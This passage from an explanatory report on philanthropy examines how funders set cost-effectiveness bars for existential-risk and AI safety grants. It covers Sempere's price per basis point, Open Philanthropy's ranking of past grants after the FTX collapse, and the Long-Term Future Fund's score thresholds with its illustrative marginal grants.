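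The table gives Sempere's results both as expected basis points and as prices per basis point. The prices, in the fifth column, are $1 million divided by the expected basis points.

| Threshold | Median price per basis point | Mean price per basis point | Expected basis points per $1 million | Price implied by the expectation | Sempere's rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum willingness to pay | $4.2 million | $5.4 million | 0.288 | $3.5 million | Fund enthusiastically if cheaper |
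| Technical AI safety research | $26.7 million | $93.8 billion | 0.136 | $7.4 million | Fund if cheaper |
| Maximum willingness to pay | $3.2 billion | $6.6 billion | 0.00066 | $1.5 billion | Refuse if more expensive |

The AI benchmark depends heavily on which average a funder uses. A funder who uses the median will pay up to $26.7 million per basis point, while one who uses the expected reduction will pay only up to $7.4 million. The lower figure is only about twice the minimum price calculated on the same basis. Zhang was comfortable paying $100 million per basis point, which is almost four times the median figure and more than thirteen times the expected-reduction figure.

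Expected values depend heavily on the most optimistic cases. Rethink Priorities found that even for fairly straightforward projects, much of the expected value in its model came from rare combinations of extreme inputs. When the model included a long future, 150,000 simulations weren't enough to settle whether an existential risk project did good or harm on average, and the answer only became stable after billions. Sempere's AI benchmark is much simpler but has the same weakness, because the expected reduction depends largely on his guess that the community has removed at most about 2% of risk. If he had guessed 1%, the expected reduction would roughly halve and the implied price would rise to about $15 million.

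### The minimum price with 2026 inputs

Sempere's inputs for the minimum price are several years old, and both have probably changed. In February 2026, 59 leaders and thinkers in existential risk and AI safety answered a survey before a summit on the subject. Their median estimate of the probability of human extinction or permanent human disempowerment before 2100 was 25%, and the middle half of the answers ran from 14% to 50%. The respondents chose to work on the problem, so their estimates are probably on the high side. Some also said that humanity could permanently lose power without the future being bad, in which case part of the 25% isn't existential risk.

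The capital is harder to estimate, so the table below assumes four amounts. The $9 billion is the middle of Sempere's range, and the other three are round numbers, not estimates of what funders hold.

| Capital for reducing existential risk | Minimum price if the risk is 14% | If it is 25% | If it is 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| $9 billion | $6.4 million | $3.6 million | $1.8 million |
| $30 billion | $21 million | $12 million | $6 million |
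| $50 billion | $36 million | $20 million | $10 million |
| $100 billion | $71 million | $40 million | $20 million |

If capital stays at $9 billion, raising the risk estimate from Sempere's middle figure of 18.5% to the survey's 25% lowers the price from $4.9 million to $3.6 million, because the money has to cover more risk. Capital only has to grow by about a third to cancel this out. At $50 billion, the minimum price is $20 million, about four times Sempere's. Capital could also grow by far more than the risk estimate, which can at most quadruple from 25%.

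More money also makes the AI benchmark less useful. At a risk of 25%, the minimum price passes $7.4 million once funders have about $18 billion. They should then be willing to pay more per basis point than technical AI safety research has cost on average. They would fund all the work available at the old price and move on to more expensive projects, so they could no longer use the benchmark to decide where to stop. This assumes that the money is available for reducing existential risk and that people and organisations can use it.

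### What guesses can support

The inputs to these estimates are guesses, which Sempere doesn't dispute. A randomised trial is impossible because nobody can observe the same century both with and without a grant. *Thresholds for funding existential risk interventions* suggests comparing people who were barely accepted to fellowships with those who narrowly missed out. That could show how a fellowship affects careers, but someone would still have to guess how many basis points a career is worth. Sempere warns that someone who pushes this kind of calculation far enough may stop trusting the results.

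The objection weakens some thresholds more than others. Combining the least favourable ends of Sempere's ranges gives a minimum price of $1 million, and combining the most favourable ends gives about $21 million. A project at $500,000 per basis point would therefore deserve funding under any of his inputs. The same method gives a maximum price between $100 million and $100 billion, so a project at $200 billion per basis point would fail under any of them. Most real proposals lie well inside these extremes, where the decision depends on the AI benchmark. That benchmark ranges from $1.8 million to $1.25 billion, which covers most of the distance between the minimum and the maximum.

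The benchmark therefore can't settle the disagreement in Zhang's thread, because its range includes one participant's $25 million, Zhang's $100 million and the $1 billion from a commenter who appears to be Habryka. Defending one of these prices would require a much better estimate of how much risk AI safety research has removed. Sempere's only argument for his upper bound of 2% is that 5% or more is clearly too high.

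The estimate for a project is usually no more reliable than the threshold. SoGive suggested applying thresholds to whole categories of work, such as projects in one region, because an average over many projects may be less misleading than a precise-looking estimate for one. This makes sense for deciding which areas to explore, but grantmakers still have to decide on each application. Sempere wrote in 2026 that he was no longer innocent enough to think such work worth the effort, given the idiosyncrasies of funding institutions.

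The guesses do much less harm when a funder compares similar projects. Suppose one programme trains an AI safety researcher for $50,000 and another trains an equally good one for $100,000. The first is twice as cost-effective whether the community has removed 1 basis point or 200, because the unknown figure affects both equally. The funder can therefore rank the two without knowing the price of a basis point. But when it compares an AI programme with a vaccine stockpile, an error in its estimate of what AI researchers achieve will affect only one side.

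## Open Philanthropy's ranking of past grants after the FTX collapse

At the end of 2022, Open Philanthropy had to reset its bar quickly. It did so by ranking past grants, without setting a dollar value on a basis point of risk reduction. Until then, its grantmakers had worked from general guidance about which requests to fund generously, which to consider carefully and which to reject. That guidance dated from a time when they expected a second large funder to share the work, but that funder disappeared within days when FTX collapsed in November 2022.

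### What the Future Fund had been giving

The FTX Future Fund had awarded $160 million by 1 September 2022, about six months after its launch, according to *Sam Bankman-Fried pledged billions to charity* (Kahn, 2022). The EA Forum's total is lower, at about $100 million, perhaps because the fund paid some grants in instalments and never delivered the rest. Haydn Belfield, commenting on Open Philanthropy's January 2023 announcement of its new bar, counted 142 published Open Philanthropy longtermist grants worth about $235 million over the 18 months from July 2021, or about $157 million a year. By Kahn's figure, the Future Fund was awarding money at roughly twice that pace.

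AI safety received a fairly small share of the fund's money. By June 2022 the fund had made about $132 million in grants and investments, including about $20 million for AI, $30 million for biological risks and recovery from catastrophes, and $34 million for effective altruism. Kahn lists $15 million for Longview, which makes its own grants, $13.9 million for the Centre for Effective Altruism, and $10 million for HelixNano, a start-up working on a universal COVID-19 vaccine. The collapse could still raise the bar for AI researchers by much more than the loss of $20 million suggests, because Open Philanthropy compared AI and biosecurity grants in one list.

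The Future Fund's staff resigned on 10 November. Fortune (2022) quoted their open letter, in which they said they were devastated that the fund would probably be unable to honour many of its commitments.

The field also lost funding it had expected but not yet received. In *Our Progress in 2023 and Plans for 2024*, Open Philanthropy's chief executive, Alexander Berger (2024), writes that the organization had predicted the Future Fund would eventually give tens of billions of dollars to reduce global catastrophic risks. He calls that prediction very wrong in hindsight. Without the Future Fund, Open Philanthropy's estimate of all future philanthropy in the area fell by more than half.

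When Open Philanthropy has no clear data, it assumes that returns to funding are logarithmic. Each doubling of a field's funding adds the same amount of value, so the value of the next dollar is inversely proportional to the field's existing funding. If a field that expected $40 billion will get only $20 billion, the next dollar does twice as much good, because better projects are still unfunded. On this assumption, Berger expected the marginal grant to become more than twice as cost-effective.

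### The pause and the stranded grantees

Karnofsky announced in November that Open Philanthropy would have to raise its longtermist bar. People who had relied on the Future Fund would now apply to Open Philanthropy, so it would have to reject a larger share of requests. It also had less money of its own, largely because shares of Meta, Facebook's parent company, had fallen. Berger later reported that its available assets fell by roughly half during 2022. Karnofsky's third reason, unrelated to the crash, was that he expected the longtermist community and Open Philanthropy's annual spending to keep growing.

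Open Philanthropy paused most new commitments in AI risk, biosecurity and effective altruism community growth because Karnofsky didn't yet know how far the bar should rise. It still honoured existing commitments and made some urgent grants, especially small ones, that seemed very likely to clear the new bar. The pause ended around the end of December 2022, although Karnofsky only announced this on 30 January 2023.

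Meanwhile, Open Philanthropy invited applications from Future Fund grantees in its own focus areas who had never received their promised money, or who had received it but wanted to set it aside for FTX's creditors. Staff planned to judge these projects by the same standard as any others, but to take into account the benefits of stability and continuity, which gave some advantage to projects already under way. They warned that they might reject a sizeable fraction. A staff member also said Open Philanthropy didn't expect to guarantee grantees against clawbacks, which are legal demands to return money already received.

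Bastian Stern of Open Philanthropy reported that the application deadline had moved from 21 January to 1 June. Donors could contribute to the programme or ask Open Philanthropy to forward them particular kinds of applications. Through the programme, Open Philanthropy recommended $753,162 to help individual grantees leave their projects and change careers. It recorded the programme's grants to organisations separately.

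### How staff ranked the grants

To find the new bar, Open Philanthropy ranked nearly all the longtermist grants it had made in the previous 18 months and some made by FTX-linked funders. The list gave staff a sample of the projects that would now compete for its money. Leaving out the FTX grants would have made the competition look weaker than it was.

Each team leader ranked their team's grants, using rough impact estimates and grantmakers' intuitions. Karnofsky then merged the lists, mostly deferring to the team leaders but adding his own judgement. This required comparing AI grants with biosecurity grants, which is harder than comparing AI grants with each other. The leaders were also judging their own teams' past decisions. If they had all been equally generous, the order would have stayed the same, but one unusually generous leader could have pushed other teams' grants below the cut.

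Of any two grants, Open Philanthropy was supposed to rank higher the one it would make if it could make only one. This rule favours large grants. Suppose a $10 million grant does 6 units of good per million dollars and a $100,000 grant does 10 units per million. The large grant ranks higher because it does 60 units of good in total, while the small one does 1. But if the budget shrinks and the funder cuts from the bottom of the list, it cuts the small grant first, even though that grant does more good per dollar. After discussing this with Stern, Karnofsky concluded that impact per dollar was the better rule. He suspected that the leaders had mostly used it anyway, since his instructions were vague.

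Staff ranked the parts, or tranches, of some grants separately, so a higher bar could mean smaller grants as well as more rejections. For example, if the first $1 million of a $3 million grant ranks very high, the second somewhat lower and the third below the bar, Open Philanthropy can offer $2 million.

### The spend-down arithmetic

Staff could use the finished list to see which past grants would have been funded under any given budget, so they next had to choose a budget. They estimated how much Open Philanthropy could spend each year while making its longtermist capital last 20 to 50 years. They assumed that longtermist work would get 30% to 50% of all its available money. Karnofsky considered this conservative because the share could end up above 50%, though it had been only about 30% up to the end of 2022.

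Suppose the capital is $100 and earns 5% a year after inflation. If the funder spends $8.02 at the end of each year, it has $96.98 left after the first year, because the capital earned $5 and the other $3.02 came out of the original sum. The next year's return is only $4.85, so spending the same amount takes a little more out of the capital, which falls to $93.80. The withdrawals keep growing until the money runs out after exactly 20 years. In general, with a return of r and a horizon of n years, the share of the initial capital that a funder can spend each year is

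r / (1 − (1 + r)^−n)

For r = 0.05, this gives 8.0% over 20 years and 5.5% over 50, the figures Open Philanthropy published. The table applies the formula to $3 billion and $5 billion, or 30% and 50% of an assumed total of $10 billion.

| Years the capital should last | Share of initial capital spent each year | Yearly budget from $3 billion | Yearly budget from $5 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 23.1% | $693 million | $1,155 million |
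| 10 | 13.0% | $389 million | $648 million |
| 20 | 8.0% | $241 million | $401 million |
| 50 | 5.5% | $164 million | $274 million |
| Forever | 5.0% | $150 million | $250 million |

Karnofsky didn't consider the difference between a 20-year and a 50-year horizon huge. Choosing 20 years over 50 raises the yearly budget by a little under half, while increasing the longtermist share from 30% to 50% raises it by two thirds. The split between causes therefore mattered more than the horizon, and Open Philanthropy was still reviewing that split.

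Under the new guidance, Open Philanthropy also chose to start spending at roughly half the rate that would use up the capital in about 20 years. That puts the starting rate at about 4% of capital a year, less than the capital's assumed return. At Belfield's figure of $157 million a year, a 4% rate implies longtermist capital of about $3.9 billion, though Open Philanthropy didn't publish such a figure.

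Several commenters thought this was too slow, given how soon they expected transformative AI. Bogdan Ionut Cirstea asked whether Open Philanthropy should at least consider spending its AI money within 5 to 10 years, which would mean spending 13% to 23% of the capital a year. Karnofsky replied in March 2023 that a median forecast well under 20 years wouldn't obviously justify spending that fast. He said Open Philanthropy might want extra capital for a "crunch time" shortly before transformative AI, when it would have a clearer idea of what to fund. He also thought that even a 10% to 25% chance of transformative AI taking longer was some reason to hold money back.

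He added that faster spending could still be right if the grants just below the bar were good enough, but after looking over the ranked list, he didn't think they were. The choice of budget therefore depended partly on the value of those marginal grants.

### Where the cut fell

Staff divided the ranked list into tiers, with the best grants in tier 1, and calculated how much they would have spent by funding everything down to tier 2, tier 3 and so on. They broadly agreed, with what Karnofsky called "a heavy dose of intuition", to fund everything in tier 4 or better. They would fund tier 5 only under certain conditions. For example, a grant shouldn't take much time to investigate, and grantmakers should avoid implying long-term support, because Open Philanthropy might later stop funding that tier.

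Grantmakers then had to judge whether a new proposal was at least as good per dollar as the weaker grants in tier 4. They could do this because they already knew some of those grants. Karnofsky said he couldn't give the public much detail about the bar because it relied on this knowledge, but he did report how much of Open Philanthropy's own past spending would have cleared it. The dollar amounts below use Belfield's total.

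| Place in the ranking | Share of longtermist dollars, previous 18 months | Approximate amount | Treatment under the new guidance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tiers 1 to 4 | 40% | $94 million | Fund |
| Tier 5 | 30% | $71 million | Fund under conditions |
| Below tier 5 | 30% | $71 million | Turn down |

Between 40% and 70% of the money would therefore have qualified. Karnofsky gave 55% as a reasonable point estimate, which corresponds to half of the tier-5 money meeting the conditions. These percentages exclude the FTX-linked grants, although staff had used some of those grants in the ranking.

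Belfield asked whether a new project now had to be better than the average longtermist grant of the past 18 months. That standard is a little too strict. If 55% of past dollars qualify, a new project has to beat the worst 45%, so the bar is just below the median dollar. The average is probably higher, because a few excellent grants can raise it.

The percentages also depend heavily on a few large grants. By Belfield's count, the ten largest made up more than half of the $235 million, and five of those ten were for AI risk. The largest, $38.9 million for the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a policy research centre, was about 17% of the total. Moving it from tier 4 to tier 5 would have cut the share in tier 4 or better by that many percentage points, unless staff had split it into tranches. The 40% is therefore a poor guide to the odds of a typical applicant asking for $50,000.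 Another commenter asked for separate figures for individuals and organisations, which would have been more useful to small applicants.

Karnofsky stressed that Open Philanthropy didn't think 45% of its past grants had been bad. Those grants had cleared a lower bar, when more money was available and fewer projects were competing for it. Grant D in the five-grant example likewise dropped out only because the budget shrank.

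Open Philanthropy agreed to help buy Wytham Abbey, an event venue near Oxford, for a group running workshops and conferences, when FTX's huge commitments made money look abundant and had lowered Open Philanthropy's own bar. Berger wrote that the grant would no longer have qualified after the collapse, and that Open Philanthropy had asked the owner to sell. He didn't see missing the new bar as much of a problem in itself. If a funder's past grants all still look good after its expected funding has halved, it was probably spending too cautiously before. He did regret not objecting to the purchase, because it damaged the reputation of people who had nothing to do with it.

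Karnofsky expected Open Philanthropy to discontinue more grants than usual, though it generally tried to give organisations time to plan.

He still expected total longtermist spending to stay flat or rise, because many more good projects now lacked another funder. If 55% of the old $235 million still qualified, Open Philanthropy would spend about $129 million on similar grants. To keep its spending flat, it would need about $106 million of new projects above the bar, and many of these could come from the Future Fund's former grantees.

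Growth in the field could also fill the gap. Berger estimated that the set of fundable projects above the bar had been growing by around 50% a year. At that rate, the 55% would reach 83% of the old total after one year and 124% after two, even without counting former FTX grantees. But catastrophic-risk grantmaking didn't increase much in 2023, when Open Philanthropy was mainly hiring more staff to assess grants.

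### How far the bar rose

Benjamin Todd, the 80,000 Hours co-founder, asked how much better the marginal grant was now than before, suggesting perhaps two or three times. Karnofsky replied that he didn't have a good answer. He said the value of longtermist grants was hard to quantify, which was largely why Open Philanthropy had ranked them.

Global health staff had raised their own bar by roughly a factor of two, mainly because available assets had fallen. Berger explained that each dollar now had to do as much good as giving $2,000 to someone who earns $50,000 a year, or roughly enough to provide an extra year of healthy life for every $50. No comparable figure exists for the longtermist bar. Berger expected marginal opportunities to become more than twice as cost-effective, but he based this on the assumption of logarithmic returns, so it doesn't measure the difference between the old cut-off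 and tier 4.

Another of Berger's observations suggests that the bar rose a lot. He wrote that global health grants cluster closely around the bar, so a slight rise excludes many of them, while grants to reduce catastrophic risks are much more spread out. If the longtermist grants were that spread out, only a large rise would have excluded 45% of the money. The inference is weaker if most of the excluded money was in a few large grants just above the old bar.

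### Value-based and budget-based bars

Karnofsky wrote that Open Philanthropy would ideally estimate the value per dollar of every grant, including unknown future grants, and then make any grant that was better than the worst one it would otherwise ever make. This would base the bar on the value of the last dollar spent. Open Philanthropy had instead based the bar on its budget, choosing a sustainable spending rate and accepting the cut-off that went with it.

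A budget-based bar can lead a fund to spend money in the wrong years. Suppose a fund has $20 million to spend over two years. There are plenty of projects this year that cost $100 million per basis point of risk removed, but next year there will only be projects at $500 million. If the fund spends $10 million each year, it removes 0.1 basis points this year and 0.02 next year, for a total of 0.12. Spending the whole $20 million this year would remove 0.2. But the fund would have to forecast next year's applications to know this.

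Open Philanthropy's spending rate implied a rough forecast of this kind. Karnofsky described the spending rate as equivalent to assuming that good projects would grow faster than capital for a few years and then at the same rate for a while. If projects outgrow capital, a dollar does more good later, which is a reason to start slowly. In the long run he wanted to be on pace to spend the capital within 20 years, and he hoped that other funders would have arrived by then.

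He had tried the value-based method himself and had seen others try it, but no attempt had produced recommendations that he believed or understood well enough to override his informal judgement. He didn't name these attempts, though Cotra's work on the last dollar had the same aim. He didn't think the formal approach was hopeless, but he thought that doing it well enough to change decisions would take far more time than anyone had yet put in, and that staff could better use that time to find and assess grants.

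This defence is reasonable for a bar that Open Philanthropy needed within weeks. The guesses behind prices per basis point vary so widely that an estimate could have supported almost any cut-off. But outsiders can't check the informal method, because they don't know which grants are in tier 4. By contrast, they can change any of Sempere's inputs they disagree with and calculate a new threshold.

### Whether to publish the tiers

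A commenter from Charity Entrepreneurship, which helps people start charities, asked Open Philanthropy to publish the full list. GiveWell and Open Philanthropy's global health staff were already very specific about the bar a new health charity had to beat. Founders planning a biosecurity charity couldn't work out their bar from the public record of past grants, because it doesn't show why each grant qualified. This made Charity Entrepreneurship more hesitant to start such projects. A published list could also help other funders find good work that Open Philanthropy was likely to drop. The commenter had once been able to criticise the Long-Term Future Fund for neglecting policy work only because that fund published its grants and its reasons for them, and said the criticism had led other funders to look into the area.

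Another participant replied that readers would treat the tiers as grades for organisations, although staff had ranked individual grants. One organisation could have projects in several tiers, and the public descriptions contained only a small part of the information behind each decision. Grantees would also want explanations, which would take staff time. The commenter from Charity Entrepreneurship suggested leaving out names and exact amounts. People might still work out some of the names, but it would be clearer that the tiers applied to grants.

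The ranking may also have been too rough to publish. One participant pointed out that staff had compiled it quickly to find a cut-off, so they had little reason to separate tier 1 carefully from tier 2. He suggested treating each grant's placement as accurate only to within one tier. If so, a grant listed in tier 5 might belong in tier 4, which Open Philanthropy would fund, or in tier 6, which it wouldn't.

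Jonas Vollmer proposed letting grantees choose whether to reveal their tiers, and volunteered the Atlas Fellowship. Peter Wildeford then volunteered Rethink Priorities, and Habryka volunteered Lightcone. Belfield objected that Open Philanthropy would have to contact 100 to 120 grantees, many of whom would want to see their tier and perhaps dispute it before agreeing. He thought this could take up senior staff's time and damage relationships, and suggested publishing only the list of grants that staff had considered. David Manheim thought that about six examples would provide more than 90% of the value, and noted that the thread had already produced a third of them. Vollmer later withdrew his proposal because he expected people to misread the tiers and argue about them unproductively, though he still wanted to know his own.

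The objections are strong against publishing a complete list but weak against publishing a few examples. The bar was "at least as good as the weaker grants in tier 4", so an applicant mainly needed to know what some of those grants were. Applicants would have learned much more from three or four descriptions, published with the grantees' consent, than from the 40% and 70% figures, and Open Philanthropy would not have had to rank the whole field in public. Several participants asked it at least to tell grantees their tiers privately, which would have avoided the public argument. Wildeford's understanding was that Open Philanthropy didn't tell them.

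### Revisions in 2023 and 2024

Karnofsky called the January exercise "very messy" and said that Open Philanthropy planned to improve on it, which might change the bar again. He went on leave in March 2023 to work directly on AI safety and later stepped down as co-chief executive. In *Our Progress in 2022 and Plans For 2023*, Berger announced a review of how Open Philanthropy divided its money between longtermist work and global health, but he did not announce a new cut-off.

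The results of that review came out in March 2024. By then, Open Philanthropy had renamed its longtermist portfolio "Global Catastrophic Risks". It kept the higher bar and aimed to roughly double its spending in the area over the next few years, but only if it found enough projects above the bar, at least for the time being. Berger explained that it wanted to avoid the "rashness and profligacy" of some grantmaking in the FTX era. He gave no new tiers or percentages, so the January 2023 figures remained the most detailed public description of the bar.

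In January 2023, Open Philanthropy started with a sustainable budget and found the bar that fit it. The 2024 plan instead held the bar fixed and let spending depend on the number of good projects. By then, about half of the assets lost in 2022 had been recovered and the total was about 25% below its level at the end of 2021, but Open Philanthropy didn't lower the bar in response.

Some early evidence suggested that the supply of good projects was growing more slowly. Berger wrote that if growth stopped, Open Philanthropy would eventually have to lower the bar or move the money to another portfolio, and that it hadn't decided which. The room for higher spending was also shrinking. Berger (2025) wrote in *Our Progress in 2024 and Plans for 2025* that by March 2025 Good Ventures was approaching the rate of giving Tuna and Moskovitz would need to spend down their fortune as they intended.

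## The Long-Term Future Fund's score threshold and its examples of marginal grants

In August 2023, the Long-Term Future Fund published its score cut-off, 2.9 on a scale from −5 to +5, and described the kinds of projects on either side of it. Its applicants could therefore learn much more about the bar than applicants to Open Philanthropy, who had to guess which grants were in tier 4. The score is less informative than it looks, but the descriptions are useful despite their fictional details.

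### How the fund scored applications

The Long-Term Future Fund assigned each application to a principal investigator, one of its managers, who weighed the project's benefits, drawbacks and cost and then scored it. Other managers could add scores. The fund made the grant if the average score exceeded the threshold at the time. For example, scores of 4 and 1.5 average 2.75, so the application would pass at a threshold of 2.5 and fail at 2.9.

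In principle, a score of zero meant that the grant was no better than burning the money, and a negative score meant that the project would do harm even if it cost nothing. In practice, managers used the scale in different ways. One manager who thought a project was slightly harmful, but was not confident about it, would still give it a low positive score so that more confident colleagues could win the vote. Another gave such projects a negative score and offered to change or delete it if others felt strongly.

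These habits could decide whether an application is funded. If a colleague gives the project 4.5, a +1 from the first manager brings the average to 2.75, while a −1 from the second brings it to 1.75, even though both managers have the same opinion of the project. An average of 2.75 would have been high enough until July 2023, but 1.75 would have been too low under every threshold the fund has reported.

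The average also came from very few people. In Zhang's *Long-Term Future Fund Ask Us Anything (September 2023)*, one manager said that two or three people usually evaluated an application, and another said the number was higher for large grants and those near the threshold. But Bergal (2023), in *Reflections on my time on the Long-Term Future Fund*, writes that by default only one manager looked at most applications before she reviewed them as chair. Most managers worked on the fund for three to ten hours a week, or less. The Long-Term Future Fund's *Closing the LTFF* explains that the part-time arrangement was deliberate, because the fund wanted the judgement of people who spent most of their time on the kind of work it funded.

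Managers rarely started from a calculation. In the Long-Term Future Fund's (2023) grant report for January 2022 to April 2023, one of them guessed that they made explicit estimates for 5% to 20% of grants. Another had made estimates for whole classes of projects, such as independent researchers or websites, and applied rules of thumb to each application. One manager more often compared an application with a "breakeven" grant, one that was only just worth making. If an applicant wanted $90,000 and the breakeven grant cost $30,000, this manager would ask whether one project like the applicant's was better than three like the breakeven one. Comparing grants per dollar in this way avoids the bias towards large grants in Open Philanthropy's original instructions.

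A manager could also mark a project down heavily and still fund it. Conjecture, an AI safety company, asked for $72,827 to bring Japanese AI researchers together with alignment researchers for two days. Caleb Parikh, who ran EA Funds, the fund's parent organisation, liked the plan. But he worried that the grant would give the company more influence, and that Conjecture might have held the workshop anyway and would spend the money on something less valuable. The fund made the grant even though he estimated that these concerns cut its cost-effectiveness to about a quarter, a figure he didn't consider very reliable.

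### Why the threshold rose from 2.0 to 2.9

The threshold was 2.0 until November 2022, 2.5 from then until July 2023, and 2.9 in August. The two increases had different causes.

The fund raised its bar at the end of 2022 because the collapse of FTX had left less money for longtermist projects as a whole. Bergal estimated the new bar from funding gaps across the field. EA Funds (2023) then adopted the corresponding spending, about $1 million a month, as the fund's target. The fund therefore set its bar before its budget, while Open Philanthropy did the reverse in January 2023. EA Funds didn't publish the reasoning behind Bergal's estimate. If managers had scored consistently over time, the new threshold would have excluded 28% of the grants the fund had made earlier in 2022.

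The threshold rose a second time because the fund was running out of money. It spent about $1 million a month from March to May 2023, and on 3 July it had $992,870.53 left, enough for one more month. While it tried to raise more, it put roughly the bottom 40% of the grants above its bar on hold, and the working threshold rose to 2.9.

The managers thought the grants on hold were worth making and expected to make several of them later. In the meantime, they tried to pass some on to other funders. Not every applicant knew their grant was on hold. One had applied at the end of April and emailed twice over the next four months without a reply, and received an apology only after a public comment about it.

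Donations were low, but the fund was also getting many more applications, and it thought they had improved. In 2020 it received 211 applications and funded 34, or 16%. In the year to March 2023 it received 878 and funded 30%. The acceptance rate almost doubled even though the bar went up at least once in that time, so a funder's acceptance rate is a poor guide to its bar. The fund had also replaced three application rounds a year with a form that was always open, which may partly explain the increase. Bergal thinks this change brought in good projects that other funders didn't see.

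EA Funds calculated that the fund needed $6.2 million for the next six months, including $200,000 for running costs. It expected about $700,000 from individual donors, which Open Philanthropy's two-for-one matching would bring to $2.1 million. By 13 September the fund had about $3.3 million, enough to spend $550,000 a month for six months. Zhang, by then one of the fund's managers, no longer considered it very short of money, though it could still have put more to good use.

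### The fictional grants of August 2023

Parikh and Zhang wanted donors to see what their next dollar would pay for. Parikh ranked all the applications from the previous six months by average score and added up their costs from the top, as in the five-grant example, to find how much the fund would have to spend at any threshold. He divided the list into groups by that running total, and he and Zhang drew applications at random from each. Zhang then altered and blended them into fictional grants.

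The published list has five funding levels. Each includes everything in the levels above it, so with $1.2 million the fund would have paid for the first two levels and $200,000 worth of projects from the third.

| Money for six months | Score threshold | AI safety grants that the fund might add at this level |
|---|---|---|
| $100,000 | Not given | Four-month fellowship for a vital senior contractor at a leading AI safety institution ($40,000); a year for a highly recommended graduate with a PhD in theoretical computer science to study new ways in which advanced models fail ($55,000) |
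| $1 million | Not given, but above 2.9 | A year for a researcher with a machine learning PhD to develop a new approach to interpretability ($120,000); four months for a physics PhD student to move into AI safety ($7,500) |
| $5 million | 2.5 | Nine months for a gifted recent master's graduate to work with a senior researcher on safety evaluations ($75,000); two weeks for a governance researcher to write about antitrust law and AI safety ($2,500) |
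| $7.5 million | 2.0 | A year for a computer science PhD graduate to start on agent foundations, the theory of how idealised agents reason, after an earlier grant without substantial results ($85,000); extra human evaluations for studies of fine-tuning methods ($11,000) |
| $10 million | Below 2.0 | Six months for a junior software engineer to continue alignment research at a notable institution ($40,000); conference travel for a PhD student whose alignment paper the managers didn't find particularly impactful ($2,000) |

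The top and bottom levels are partly thought experiments. With only $100,000, many managers would probably have quit, and the rest would have spent their time referring applicants to other funders. With $10 million, the threshold would have been the lowest in the fund's history, and the fund might instead have looked for better projects itself or reconsidered its policy of not saving money across years. The $1 million level was the realistic worst case because the fund had roughly that much in reserves and firm promises at the time.

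A reader pointed out that the random draw gave every application the same chance, whatever its size, when donors should care about where a typical dollar goes. The fund's grants ranged from about $2,000 at the 5th percentile to $169,000 at the 95th. If a group contains nine grants of $10,000 and one of $160,000, the large grant accounts for 64% of the money but has a one-in-ten chance of being picked in each draw. The list may therefore overstate how much of an extra donation would go to short visits and conference travel.

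Funding depended on cause area as well as score. Some managers and advisers would have refused all biosecurity grants at the $100,000 level. By September 2023 the fund had decided to direct nearly all of its limited money to AI alignment, so a biosecurity researcher now had a lower chance of funding than an alignment researcher with the same score.

### What an extra million dollars bought

The table is effectively a demand curve for funding, since it lists how much money the acceptable applicants would use at each threshold. It gives two exact points, $5 million at a threshold of 2.5 and $7.5 million at 2.0. The grants on hold provide a rough third point. They scored above the old threshold of 2.5 but below the new one of 2.9, and made up about 40% of the grants above 2.5. If they were of average size, the grants above 2.9 would have cost about $3 million over six months.

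On these figures, each tenth of a point cut from the threshold added about $500,000 in grants, both from 2.9 to 2.5 and from 2.5 to 2.0. Acceptable projects therefore didn't suddenly run out as the threshold fell. Similarly, raising the threshold from 2.0 to 2.5 would have excluded 28% of the 2022 grants, and the same change would cut a third of the money in the 2023 list.

The work that an additional $1 million bought changed considerably from one funding level to the next. If the largest AI safety stipend at each level is taken as typical, $1 million at the $1 million level bought about 8 years of work from researchers with machine learning PhDs. At the $5 million level, it bought 10 years from recent master's graduates with a senior collaborator. At the $7.5 million level, it bought almost 12 years from people whose first grant had produced little, and at the $10 million level, it bought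 12.5 years from junior engineers.

The cost of a year's work therefore fell by only a third, from $120,000 at the $1 million level to $80,000 at the $10 million level. If the fund's ranking reflects value per dollar, its managers must have expected the junior engineer to achieve less than two thirds as much in a year as the interpretability researcher. They may have expected far less, but four hypothetical stipends aren't enough to tell how much less.

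In the August appeal, two managers assessed how useful the next few million dollars would be. Oliver Habryka thought the next $1.3 million was among the best opportunities he had seen as a grantmaker, partly because many people from the MATS training programme had applied for money to continue their research. He was unsure about funding beyond roughly $2 million, and later gave the fund's very limited staff as one reason he wanted only a modest amount. Lawrence Chan, a guest manager who had just evaluated a batch of AI safety applications, wanted to fund between a third and a half of them and thought the fund could use another $2 million to $3 million. Both amounts are well below what the fund would need to reach the table's lower levels.

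The curve applies only to applications from early 2023. Before November 2022, the fund had never spent as much as $7.5 million in six months at the same threshold of 2.0, because it hadn't received enough applications that good. Parikh and Zhang assumed that applications wouldn't improve if the fund had more money, which they considered conservative. Extra money might attract stronger applicants, and the bar would then fall more slowly than the table shows.

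### The typical borderline applicant

Zhang also described a typical borderline applicant to the fund. This person is finishing, or has just finished, an undergraduate degree at an Ivy League or comparable university. They want funding for 6 to 12 months of independent research in AI safety or biosecurity. Their mentor, a fairly prominent researcher, is excited about the project, but the fund's managers aren't. Alternatively, they want funding to take an introductory AI safety course, or to read and think about which catastrophic risks matter most so that they can change career accordingly.

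They have attended effective altruism groups or conferences and seem more capable than average, but nothing about them is exceptional. Stronger evidence of dedication, talent or relevant experience would help them. Signs of dishonesty, a tendency to act recklessly on their own, or rumours about their conduct too minor for a formal investigation would count against them.

Zhang thought the median application of this kind would score just above 2.0 and slightly below 2.5. The fund would therefore have narrowly accepted it in October 2022, when the threshold was 2.0, and narrowly rejected the same application a few months later, when the threshold was 2.5. With a threshold of 2.9, it would have had little chance.

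The funded research was only a small part of the reason for making such a grant. When the Long-Term Future Fund (2023) took questions that September, Daniel Eth, another guest manager, said the main expected benefit was the chance that the person would turn out to be surprisingly good at alignment research. A large share of these grants could therefore fail without the fund having been wrong to make them. The higher threshold excluded the people managers knew least about, who could most easily have surprised them.

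Eth didn't think the summer's threshold would last. Over longer periods, he expected the marginal alignment grant across the longtermist community to be only slightly better than Zhang's borderline case. Another manager spoke of the fund's bar coming back down to where the longtermist bar "should" be. Both saw the 2.9 threshold as the result of a cash shortage rather than a considered judgement about which research was worth funding.

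### The borderline cases of November 2023 and November 2024

The Long-Term Future Fund updated its examples twice. By November 2023, donations had recovered somewhat and the fund could estimate its bar more closely, so it replaced the five levels with ten fictional grants. Each was based on one to three real applications from roughly the previous three months that it had narrowly rejected for lack of money. In November 2024 it described nine more grants, some of which it had narrowly accepted and others narrowly rejected over six months.

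| | November 2023 | November 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Grants described | 10, all rejected | 9, accepted or rejected |
| Total cost | $467,000 | $566,000 |
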